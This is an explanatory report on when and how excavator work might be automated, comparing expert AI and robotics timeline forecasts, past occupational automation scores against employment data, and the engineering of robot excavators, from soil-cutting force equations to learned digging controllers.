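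Cotra's claim about learning is the weak point in the argument. An AI that improves AI research might get much better at learning from text and code without improving as much at learning from contact with soil. But if Cotra is right, the shortage of robot data would stop being a serious obstacle, and the gap between the Automated Coder and capable robots could be just a few years.

She uses three thresholds to describe how far automation has gone in a sector. *Adequacy* is the first time machines can produce anything at all without people. *Parity* is the first time removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. *Supremacy* is the first time removing the people would increase output.

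This table illustrates the thresholds with invented figures for an earthworks crew that moves 1,000 cubic yards a day. The crew has excavators, trucks, a bulldozer, a foreman, a surveyor and a mechanic.

| Stage | Output if the people leave | Output if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crew | 0 | 1,000 |
| Adequacy | 50 | 900 |
| Parity | 500 | 400 |
| Supremacy | 1,050 | 100 |

Removing the operator from the cab isn't enough for adequacy. Bedrock's driverless sites still need people to plan the work and to refuel and repair the excavators, and the digging would soon stop if everyone left. Even if software filled trucks faster than the best operator in the world, the automated crew as a whole would fall short of adequacy if no machine could change a burst hose.

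Retrofit kits may also delay parity. An excavator with a kit still has a seat and levers, so if the software fails, a person can climb in and drive. As long as there are enough trained operators, losing the AI disrupts the crew's work relatively little. The AI becomes hard to do without once the operators have retired or the manufacturers have stopped fitting cabs.

Self-sufficient AI and driverless digging could therefore arrive at different times. Driverless machines could load most of the trucks in open-pit mines long before AI could make its own chips and repair its own power stations. Self-sufficient AI would need to automate only enough mines and building sites to supply itself, so people could still be digging trenches for water pipes in the street after it arrived.

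### Why Timothy B. Lee expects it to take fifty years

Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated Cotra in Asterisk. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is about 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. His main reason is that in his years of writing about robots, they have taken longer to develop than he expected.

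One of Lee's examples is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver food along pavements at four miles an hour. Lee visited the company six years before the debate and wrote that its robots seemed to be on the verge of spreading everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, though he suspects the cost of maintenance and the low profit on each delivery. Brooks adds, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and a companion post from 2026, that each delivery still involves at least three people: someone who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by to take over.

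Lee applies the same reasoning to humanoid robots. He thinks going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. Even with excellent software, a robot wouldn't be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out.

This objection is less serious for excavators, because contractors already buy them, run them for years and know how to repair them. The electronics in a retrofit kit have to survive dust and vibration, but the excavator's arm is already durable.

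Lee also expects specialised robots to spread faster than humanoids. He thinks it will usually be cheaper to have a simple machine do 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Driverless excavators are such machines, so software could be doing most of the world's digging in 15 years even if Lee is right that self-sufficient AI will take 50. A boom in driverless excavators wouldn't show that he was wrong, but he told Cotra that he would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly.

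### What self-driving cars suggest

Both sides use self-driving cars as evidence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012. According to Lee, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which meant cutting failures by a factor of 100.

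Since then the service has grown quickly. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Brooks had expected it to reach ten major cities that year, up from five in 2025. In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company plans to expand its fleet from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to people familiar with the plans (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

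Self-driving cars took a long time to become reliable, then grew quickly in number from a small base. Cotra thinks software was the main thing holding them back, and the recent growth fits that view. If she is right, better AI could make other machines reliable sooner. But 20,000 taxis would still be a tiny share of the cars on American roads, which is Lee's point about scale.

The cars also depend on people more than the word "driverless" implies. Brooks describes customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. Hubbard reports that the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

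Excavators are in some ways easier to automate than taxis. They move slowly, can work on fenced sites, and can usually lower the bucket and wait if the software can't determine what to do. But an excavator changes the ground with every pass, and a contractor may leave a site within weeks, while Waymo can drive the same streets thousands of times. On large, fenced sites, autonomous excavators should therefore become reliable sooner than autonomous taxis did, but they might not on small street jobs.

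### Moravec's paradox and slower forecasts for remote work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often hard to automate, while tasks people find hard, such as long division, are often easy to automate. If this pattern holds for advanced AI, a machine could do a physicist's job well before it could do a plumber's.

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argues that AI has its biggest advantage on tasks that human brains aren't optimised for. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as online research. Erdil expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it takes on more ordinary human skills.

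Excavation is a mixed case. People have no innate skill at working an excavator's controls, so controlling the arm may be a bit more like chess than like walking. But noticing that a worker is about to step behind the machine takes the kind of perception that people find effortless and engineers have struggled to automate.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) includes a worked example of how long the paradox could delay physical automation. In the example, the world's AI computing power grows by about 22% a year, and machines fully automate cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92 years.

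That 80-year gap comes almost entirely from the example's inputs. Computing power in the example grows by a factor of ten million between the two dates, which in effect assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would be about 23 years. If physical work also needed only 1,000 times as much computing, the gap would be about ten years. The example shows how a long delay could arise, but it gives little reason to expect one of 80 years.

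Erdil's own forecast covers only remote work. His median is about 20 years until AI can do all of it, with around a 30% chance within ten. He starts from the wages of jobs that people could do from home, roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also doubts that AI could speed up its own development enormously just by improving its software, because researchers need computing power and real-world data as well as ideas.

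AI has advanced quickly since Erdil wrote this, as METR's time horizons show, so a median of 20 years for automating remote work looks too long. Even if that median is right, excavators could be automated sooner. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job would be *sufficient* to run a robot, but it isn't necessary for every kind of robot, since Bedrock's driverless excavators started work before any such AI existed.

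### Whether brains or bodies are the limit

Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because of their control software. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are also far from good enough.

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that AI learned to recognise speech, label images and write text partly because engineers already had good ways of recording sound, pictures and words, but that they have no such tradition for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at a Swedish laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

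Companies such as Tesla and Figure are training humanoids largely on video of people working, which doesn't record any of those sensations. Brooks predicted in 2025 that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

Smarter AI might not improve robot hardware quickly. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that engineers have to test new sensors and artificial muscles in the real world, for example to see whether a touch-sensitive material survives a month of heavy use. AI could reduce the number of trials but probably not eliminate them. One reader replied that a superhuman AI wouldn't need to wait for new hardware, because people can already learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, and a superintelligence should do at least as well.

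Roboticists disagree among themselves too. In Dwarkesh's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will be able to run a household without help.

Nearly all of this dispute doesn't apply to digging itself. Operators work by watching the bucket and feeling the machine react, not by touching the soil, and remote operators manage with much less feedback than that. An excavator doesn't have to balance on two legs or use the precision gears that, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, limit the production of humanoids. If a person can do a digging job from a trailer using cameras and controls, then the machine's body and sensors are good enough for that job, and only automated control is missing.

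Remote operation offers a practical test of whether AI or hardware is the limit. A contractor could list everything an experienced operator can do remotely at a reasonable speed. Better AI could automate those tasks without new hardware. The list would probably include bulk digging and truck loading. It wouldn't include coupling a hydraulic hose, unhooking a load or uncovering a gas pipe with a hand shovel, and Brooks's argument about touch fully applies to those tasks.

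### The last few percent of the work

Binder thinks that when machines can do most of a job, the part they can't do holds back output less than people assume. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all move to that one, so output can grow 20-fold before the economy runs short of workers. He expects that by then somebody will have automated the last task as well.

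The economists Jones and Tonetti give more weight to the tasks that remain unautomated. In their model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They call this the problem of "weak links."

Binder's reasoning also implies a limit on how much output per worker can rise, and the main disagreement is about how high that limit is. If people must do a share h of the work, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most 1/h. With h at 5%, the limit is 20. For a crew replacing a water main, h might be 40%, counting the work of locating pipes, fitting the new one, directing traffic and maintaining the machines. The limit would then be 2.5, even with an excavator that dug instantly. The 40% is illustrative, but workers rate locating underground services and repairing equipment as important enough that 5% looks too low for this kind of job.

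Lee adds that the leftover tasks are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at that mine. Workers therefore can't gather in one place and share out the remaining tasks, which Binder's arithmetic requires them to do.

This affects some earthmoving jobs much more than others. A mine with 20 excavators in one pit could employ a small team of mechanics who go to whichever machine needs them. A contractor with 20 excavators on 20 streets would need somebody at each one. That person would have little to do most of the time, so they might as well drive the excavator.

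Specialised machines and redesigned jobs could both shrink the remainder. Binder notes that factories need dexterity partly because engineers designed them around human hands. Manufacturers could, for example, build excavators with couplings that connect hoses automatically, but a street full of old pipes that nobody mapped accurately is harder to redesign.

### How far incentives shorten the delay

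Cotra is sceptical that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. AI companies already try to automate their own research, and if their suppliers move slowly, they can take over the suppliers' work. She expects AI companies to train robots on the physical tasks that hold up chip production, because those tasks are worth the most money.

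Lee isn't convinced that automation is always profitable. He doubts that a chip factory would run dramatically faster without its staff, since it has probably automated most of the routine work already. The remaining staff have knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work much of it out through trial and error.

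Her estimate of a couple of years applies to the AI industry, but most excavator owners aren't in it. A company building a data centre or a chip factory may lose far more from a month's delay than it spends on operators' wages, so it has good reason to pay for machines that can dig all night. A small contractor who digs drains has much less to gain. Driverless excavators could therefore reach a few huge sites quickly and the rest of the trade years later.

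Brooks expects a long delay almost regardless of incentives. New software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the whole economy, such as electricity in the home and shipping containers, took more than 50 years of continuous deployment. Binder answers that AGI would spread more like a wave of skilled workers looking for jobs than like cars or trains. Companies adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet.

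The software in driverless excavators could improve overnight across a whole fleet. But someone still has to buy the equipment, install it and persuade the site manager to allow it.

Binder calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when asking whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend three or four years on an operator's apprenticeship.

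## How have earlier forecasts about machine operators turned out?

Forecasters like Binder and Cotra start with AI progress and estimate its effect on jobs. Other researchers start with a list of occupations and score how easily machines could do the tasks in each one. In the best-known scores, from 2013, excavator operators were among the easiest workers in the economy to replace. But the United States now has more construction equipment operators than it had then, and newer studies give similar jobs some of the lowest scores.

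### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers began by labelling 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They read O*NET's description of each job and gave it a 1 if they thought "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if they thought it couldn't.

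A computer program then extended these judgements to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne thought three bottlenecks would hold automation back: perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence. They measured the first with three O*NET ratings (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space), creativity with two (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and social intelligence with four, including persuasion and negotiation.

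The program, called a Gaussian process classifier, gives similar scores to jobs with similar ratings. It uses a job's nine ratings, x, to estimate a number f(x), and converts that number into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The probability is 50% when f is 0 and 95% when f is about 2.9. The program also gives a probability of roughly 50% to a job that resembles none of the 70.

Construction equipment operators scored 0.95, which is the estimated chance that machines could do the whole job, not the share of operators who would lose their jobs. Excavating machine operators, a separate occupation in the official statistics, scored 0.94, the same as accountants. Heavy truck drivers scored 0.79 and carpenters 0.72. Pipelayers, who often work in the trench that the excavator has dug, scored 0.62.

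Neither operating job was among the 70, so the scores don't come from anyone's judgement about whether a computer could run an excavator. The most similar labelled job was probably "industrial truck and tractor operators", which includes forklift drivers. The group had marked it as automatable.

The nine ratings also miss much of what makes excavation difficult. None of them measures perception directly. Frey and Osborne used cramped work space as their sign of an unstructured workplace, but an open building site can be chaotic without being cramped. Operators also need little originality or persuasion, so those ratings did little to lower their risk score. Even manual dexterity, which one might expect to protect a job, averaged 36 among high-risk jobs and only 22 among low-risk jobs, many of which are in management and the professions.

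Frey and Osborne were a little surprised by the high scores in construction. They attributed them to prefabrication, which moves building work into factories where robots can do it under controlled conditions. That explanation makes sense for wall panels but not for foundations, which have to be dug on site.

They tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and using it to predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one job that the group had called automatable and one that it hadn't, the classifier rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the classifier could reproduce the group's opinions, but not that those opinions were right.

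The Oxford group may have somewhat overestimated how many jobs could be automated. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked 101 robotics experts and 200 AI experts to classify the same 70 jobs. The Oxford group had marked 37 as automatable, while the robotics experts marked 29 on average and the AI experts 31. Labels from these larger groups would probably have produced lower scores overall, though not necessarily for machine operators.

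### Employment since 2010

Frey and Osborne used employment figures for 2010, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 404,900 construction equipment operators. By 2024 the bureau's count had risen 33%, to 539,500.

The figures for excavating machine operators are harder to interpret. Their number fell 27% in three years, from 65,160 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* to 47,530 in the May 2011 edition. But this fall came before Frey and Osborne published, and the construction slump after the financial crisis is a much more likely cause than automation.

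The category later narrowed to surface mines, so the older and newer figures can't be joined into one series. Under the new definition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 35,720 operators in May 2021. Office Blues, a website that republishes the official data, gives 34,480 for May 2025, about 3% fewer.

Many of the excavator operators who dropped out of this category probably joined the construction equipment operators, which would explain some of that group's 33% increase. But even if all 47,530 had moved, the group would still have grown by more than 20% without them.

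This growth doesn't refute Frey and Osborne. They estimated what would become technically possible "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and the second decade ends in 2033. They did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost, and they warned that cheap labour, expensive equipment or regulation could slow automation. Employment can also rise while machines take over part of the work.

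However, they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers replacing workers in the jobs with the highest probabilities "relatively soon". If that means within about ten years, they were wrong about operators. The question used to assign the labels was even stricter. It asked whether the equipment of 2013 could do every task in a job, and even Bedrock's driverless excavators can't do everything an operator does.

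Comparing high-scoring jobs with low-scoring ones is a fairer test of the scores. Researchers at the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compared employment in 2019 and 2024 for 73 occupations with Frey and Osborne scores. Jobs with high or moderate scores did worse than jobs with low scores, although wages rose in all three groups. This mildly supports the scores as a ranking of jobs in general, but it is weak evidence about operators, who did well over the longer period despite a score near the top.

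### What the official projections assume

In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of construction equipment operators would rise by another 4%, to 559,000, by 2034. Its main reason was that many roads, bridges, and water and sewer systems need repair. A careers website that lists jobs by O*NET code gives a projected fall of 0.4% for excavator operators in surface mines over the same decade.

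The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that total US employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, while office and administrative support jobs will fall by 4%, partly because of AI. By contrast, the Bureau's *Construction Laborers and Helpers* projects 6% growth for that group, although Frey and Osborne gave construction labourers a 0.88 probability of computerisation.

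These projections don't show that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considered digging robots and ruled them out. The Bureau says it generally adjusts for new technology conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change, and a few driverless excavators may not be enough evidence. To decide which occupations generative AI would affect, it used published exposure scores, which rate how much of a job AI could help with or do but would tend not to account for machines that dig on their own.

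The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of operators would grow 23% between 2010 and 2020, to about 500,000. That growth seems to have come late. The projection implied roughly 450,000 operating engineers, who make up about nine-tenths of the group, but the Bureau counted 402,870 in May 2020. The comparison is rough because the 2020 survey leaves out the self-employed. By 2024 the total number of operators had passed 500,000. The Bureau was right that employment would grow but expected it too soon, and anyone who read Frey and Osborne's scores as a forecast of job losses was wrong.

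### Why newer scores put the same jobs near the bottom

Once chatbots became widely used, researchers began to score occupations by how much a language model could help with them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released with the 2026 projections, combines several of these scores to sort occupations into four groups. According to the technology news site TechInformed, three of its five sources compare what AI can do with the tasks or abilities each job requires, and the other two track how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot and match those uses to tasks at work.

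Machine operators will almost certainly score low on the usage measures, because they can't use a chatbot to swing a bucket the way a web developer can use one to work on code.

The table compares some of Frey and Osborne's probabilities with newer ratings. The percentiles come from Singulariki's *AI exposure across work*, an unofficial website that ranks 916 occupations by a Microsoft score for how applicable AI assistants are to each job. The rating for excavating machine operators comes from an unofficial prototype of a careers service for New York State, which uses O*NET's job title.

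| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Newer AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Excavating machine operators | 0.94 | Least exposed fifth of New York jobs |
| Rail-track laying equipment operators | 0.89 | 0th percentile on Microsoft's score |
| Paving and surfacing equipment operators | 0.83 | 1st percentile on Microsoft's score |
| Logging equipment operators | 0.79 | 1st percentile on Microsoft's score |
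| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | Highest of the official exposure groups |

The ranking reversed only partly. Frey and Osborne also expected computers to take over most office support work, and the latest official projections are consistent with that. Manual jobs changed most, falling from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

This happened because the people who built the scores were thinking about different technologies, not because excavators became harder to automate. In 2013, Google's driverless cars were a prominent example of progress in AI, and Frey and Osborne wrote about sensors, mobile robots and vehicles that a computer could steer. They considered farm vehicles and forklifts "imminently automatable" and expected creative work, including mathematics, to take much longer to automate. The newer scores come from people studying software that reads and writes.

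A low AI exposure score is therefore poor evidence that an operator's job is safe from automation. Paving equipment operators, for example, are near the very bottom of Microsoft's ranking. Yet McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* reports that robot trials have been more successful in groundworks and roadworks than elsewhere on building sites, and it singles out driverless pavers and autonomous rollers.

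Adding robots to the scores would help only if they were the kind likely to replace operators. McKinsey also assesses which construction tasks humanoids might do in ten or more years, based on how much dexterity and teamwork each task needs, how easy it is to train a robot for it, and how orderly the workplace is. Its example for earthworks is collecting terrain data during surveys, which is reasonable because a humanoid has no advantage over an excavator at digging. But a score based on humanoids would still be of very little use for predicting what happens to operators, because the machine most likely to replace them is an excavator with a retrofit kit.

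### Predictions with dates

Physics Today's *Robot automation in industry will displace some workers* (2016) reports a forecast from the research firm Forrester that automation could eliminate up to 16% of construction and extraction jobs by 2025. Forrester expected the net loss to be smaller because automation would also create jobs in areas such as software, design and maintenance.

Employment in these occupations rose rather than falling by anything like 16%. Zack Fritz, an economist at a US builders' association, told ENR that it had grown by 22% in the decade before the official projections for 2023 to 2033. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 6.4 million of these jobs in May 2025.

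Rising employment doesn't disprove Forrester's forecast, since there might have been even more jobs without automation. But if automation had removed 16% of jobs, there would have been about 7.6 million without it (6.4 million divided by 0.84), and machines would have replaced about 1.2 million workers. Driverless excavators can have replaced very few of them, since Bedrock's first ones began work in 2026. The forecast is still hard to fault because Forrester's "up to 16%" includes zero.

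The consultancy McKinsey put the automation potential of predictable physical work in construction at 70%, and that of unpredictable physical work at 38%, according to Tank Transport's *Robots Will Disrupt Construction Industry*. McKinsey gave no date for these estimates, and the percentages are difficult to check because work that could be automated may not be for decades. But ranking predictable work higher seems right, since companies have automated the most repetitive work first.

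The Midwest Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, used McKinsey's percentages to forecast that robots could displace or replace 2.7 million construction jobs by 2057. Tank Transport reports that the institute gave operating engineers an automation potential of 88%, partly because self-driving heavy equipment already existed. That is higher than McKinsey's 70% for predictable physical work, and it looks too high for a job that includes locating buried pipes, working among a crew and fixing the machine.

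It's too early to check the 2057 date, but one assumption behind it already looks doubtful. The institute assumed that employment in the trades it studied would grow by 6.5% per decade, while construction and extraction jobs as a whole grew by 22% in the decade to 2023. A forecast of how many jobs robots will replace depends on how much building there will be, which forecasters can misjudge even if they are right about the robots.

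Some forecasts have also come true. Frey and Osborne noted in 2013 that the mining company Rio Tinto was trying to replace labour at its Australian mines with computer-controlled vehicles, and driverless trucks did become established in mining. Bedrock aimed to have excavators working without operators in 2026 and did so. But one company meeting its own target is weak evidence about manufacturers' promises in general, because companies have good reason to publicise the deadlines they meet and not the ones they miss.

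A launch date also gives little indication of how long the technology took to reach the market. The same Physics Today item from January 2016 describes THOR, an 18-ton excavator in Germany that repeatedly scooped up dirt and dumped it onto a truck. Bedrock's excavators started doing that job commercially with empty cabs about ten years later. THOR showed that robots could load trucks, but an operator who left the trade because of it would have missed a decade of work.

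## How does a robot excavator dig, and how well?

A robot excavator maps the ground, picks a spot to dig, and adjusts the bucket's path as the soil resists. In experiments by universities and companies, the best machines have loaded loose material about as fast as a human operator. They have done worse in hard ground, and they take much longer than people to remove buried objects. Most of the experiments lasted only minutes or hours, and several compared the robot with just one person.

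### The force needed to cut soil

The soil's resistance limits how deep a bucket can cut before the machine stalls. Engineers often estimate it with the fundamental equation of earthmoving, which treats the tool as a flat blade pushing on the soil until a wedge breaks away. Wagner, Soylemezoglu and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *In-Situ Soil-Property Estimation and Bayesian Mapping with a Simulated Compact Track Loader*, write it as

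f = γ d² w N_γ + c d w N_c + Q N_Q + c_a d w N_a

The first term comes from the weight of the wedge, the second from soil sticking together, the third from loose soil lying on top of the wedge, and the last from soil sticking to the blade.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Force on the blade |
| d, w | Depth of the cut and width of the blade |
| γ | Weight of the soil per cubic metre |
| c | Cohesion, how strongly the soil sticks together |
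| c_a | Adhesion, how strongly the soil sticks to the metal |
| Q | Surcharge, the weight of loose soil on top of the wedge |
| φ, δ | Friction angles within the soil, and between soil and metal |
| ρ | Angle of the blade |
| β | Angle of the surface along which the wedge breaks away |
| α | Slope of the ground |

The N factors are plain numbers that depend only on the angles. With η = δ + ρ + φ + β, they are

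N_γ = (cot ρ + cot β) sin(α + φ + β) / (2 sin η)

N_c = cos φ / (sin β sin η)

N_Q = sin(α + φ + β) / sin η

N_a = −cos(ρ + φ + β) / (sin ρ sin η)

This example assumes a blade 1 metre wide, set at 45° on flat ground with no loose soil on top, and a wedge that breaks away at 30°. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes two suitable soils. The soft one weighs 19,500 newtons per cubic metre and has no cohesion. The hard one weighs only slightly more but has a cohesion of 105,000 newtons per square metre and an adhesion of half that. The friction angles are about 32° within each soil and 23° against the metal.

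At a depth of 20 cm in the soft soil, N_γ is about 1.56 and the force is 19,500 × 0.2² × 1 × 1.56, or about 1,200 newtons (1.2 kN). In the hard soil, weight contributes 1.3 kN, cohesion 46.5 kN and adhesion 5.7 kN.

| Depth of cut | Force in soft soil | Force in hard soil |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.3 kN | 26.4 kN |
| 20 cm | 1.2 kN | 53.5 kN |
| 30 cm | 2.7 kN | 81.2 kN |

Doubling the depth quadruples the force in the soft soil, because the weight term grows with the square of depth. In the hard soil it roughly doubles the force, because most of the resistance comes from cohesion. Soil type affects the force far more than doubling the depth does. At 20 cm, the hard soil resists about 44 times as strongly as the soft soil.

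The force also changes during a single stroke as loose soil builds up in front of the blade. A fifth of a cubic metre of the soft soil weighs 3.9 kN and would add about 4.4 kN to the force, more than three times what is needed to cut 20 cm deep without that buildup. The equation is still an approximation because it leaves out the force needed to push the teeth into the ground or speed up the blade, and it assumes the soil is the same throughout the wedge.

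### Why digging is hard to control

A robot usually doesn't know what kind of soil it is about to cut. Cameras and laser scanners show the surface, but the soil can change with depth and across a site. If the software sends the bucket along a fixed path through soil that is too strong, the machine can't follow the path and may stall.

Wagner and colleagues give the example of a bulldozer filling a ditch, with strong clay near the ditch and weaker loam farther away. The blade can scrape off only thin layers of clay, so it may be quicker to fetch the loam and push it across the clay. Planning this requires knowing where the clay is, so Wagner and colleagues use the blade as a sensor. A neural network estimates the soil's properties from how the machine moves and the force on the blade, then records them on a map. They have tested this only in simulation.

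The hydraulics cause a different problem. On most excavators, the joystick controls a low-pressure oil circuit called the pilot stage, which opens the large main valves that drive the arm. These valves, which manufacturers chose to suit human operators, have a large dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no movement.

*HEAP* (Jud, Kerscher and colleagues, 2021) reports how quickly the cylinders on a 12-ton excavator at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, respond to a command to change speed. With high-performance servo valves, a cylinder completed 90% of the change in 35 milliseconds. With electric valves on the standard pilot stage, it took 680 milliseconds when gravity helped the movement and 850 when it didn't. A bucket moving at half a metre a second travels over 40 cm in 850 milliseconds.

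Motors that moved the joystick were about as slow as the electric pilot valves, so most of the delay probably comes from the main valves. A retrofit kit that doesn't change the hydraulics would therefore have about the same delay. Fitting servo valves would reduce it, but large machines would need large, expensive ones. Some newer excavators can build up pressure before the main valves open, which should also reduce the delay.

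Software can also learn to allow for the delay. *A General Approach for the Automation of Hydraulic Excavator Arms* describes a learned controller that followed paths more accurately than a commercial grading controller hand-tuned by experts. *Precision at Speed* (2026) presents a method meant to learn such control from less practice, and tests it on a neural network that predicts how fast each joint will move after a command.

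The robot often can't sense the bucket properly either. Jud and colleagues chose laser scanners because they work better than cameras in heavy dust, but the excavator's own arm still blocks part of the view from a scanner on the cab. *Joint-State Inference for Autonomous Excavators Using Cab-View Vision-Control Fusion* (2026) tries to estimate the arm's position from a cab camera and the commands sent to the machine. This could make retrofits cheaper because the arm would need fewer sensors, although the experiments so far are in simulation.

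Finally, every scoop changes the ground, so the software must keep choosing new places to dig. Noise in the measurements makes this harder. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Target Selection to Digging*, recorded 1,062 height maps of undisturbed soil. A simple rule, "dig at the highest point", moved the target 300 times by more than 10 cm. Their software switches only if a new target is clearly better and stays better for three maps in a row, and it moved the target that far only once.

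### From a map to a finished pit

The first robot excavators avoided most of these problems by sensing very little. LUCIE, a research machine described in 1995, dug without any view of its surroundings. A truck-loading robot from 1998 had a laser scanner, but it could recognise only one model of truck and handle only one uniform soil.

In *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023), Terenzi and Hutter describe a much more complete system that they built on HEAP, the ETH machine whose valves Jud and colleagues had tested. HEAP is a walking excavator, with wheels on four movable legs. By 2021 its self-balancing chassis had run for hundreds of hours, partly under remote control, on slopes of up to 45° and in deep mud.

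To map the site, someone first drives the excavator around it while a laser scanner on the machine records the ground. Software turns the scan into a grid of ground heights, measured at points 10 cm apart. The user then draws the pit in Google Earth Pro and marks where the excavator may dump soil and which areas the machine must avoid. In the main experiment, the user also had to mark a wire fence that the scanner couldn't detect.

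Next, the software plans a route. An excavator can't drive over a hole it has just dug, and a badly placed heap can block its way hours later. The software divides the site into sections and orders them so that the machine can always reach the ground it still has to dig. Within each section, the excavator digs in parallel lanes while backing away.

At each stop, the planner divides the area within reach into five zones. The excavator digs mainly in front and dumps to the sides or behind. The planner gives priority to dumping places that are close to where the soil has to end up and that don't need a long swing. Sometimes the excavator has to put soil down and move it again later.

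It then plans the stroke, in which the bucket pushes into the ground, drags towards the machine and curls closed. The software simulates 30 possible starting points and chooses the one that should collect the most soil. On average, its choice comes within about 10% of the best possible load. Searching a regular grid of points would take 150 simulations to do as well.

During the stroke, the software calculates how fast each joint must move to keep the bucket on its path, then corrects the speeds as the arm moves. The stroke ends when the bucket is full, is about to hit the machine or leaves the digging zone. After each scoop, the software checks how much soil is left and how much of the surface is more than 10 cm from its target height. Once both are low enough, the excavator smooths the floor with its bucket and drives to its next stop.

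In the main experiment, the system dug a pit 15.6 metres long, 11.5 metres wide and about 1 metre deep in 4 hours and 25 minutes. It took 380 scoops, not counting the smoothing. Driving took 12 minutes and route planning 7, so the system spent nearly all the time moving the arm. The average cycle took 32 seconds.

Terenzi and Hutter compare the robot's cycle time with a figure of 30 seconds for human operators, taken from another published study. They warn that cycle times depend on the machine, the soil and how the operator unloads, and no human operator dug the same pit for comparison. The floor of the finished pit was off by 7.2 cm on average. That may be accurate enough for rough excavation, but fine grading would need greater accuracy.

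The planning can also fail. In one simulation, the user banned dumping behind all the lanes, and the excavator got stuck when it ran out of places to put the soil.

### Learning to dig in a simulator

Terenzi and Hutter's system digs with a stroke whose general shape is fixed. An alternative is reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Learning this way on a real excavator would take years and probably break things, so researchers normally use a simulator.

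*Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* (2024), also from ETH, describes a controller trained entirely in simulation. It adjusts the stroke to the soil without being given the soil's properties, avoids stalling, and does not dig below a set depth. The researchers used it to dig a complete trench and found its performance competitive with a professional operator's.

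Grütter and colleagues used the same approach to pick up boulders with an ordinary digging bucket. Several times a second, their controller receives the positions and speeds of the joints, estimates of the forces on them, its own recent commands, and 20 laser points on the rock. It then outputs a speed for each of five joints.

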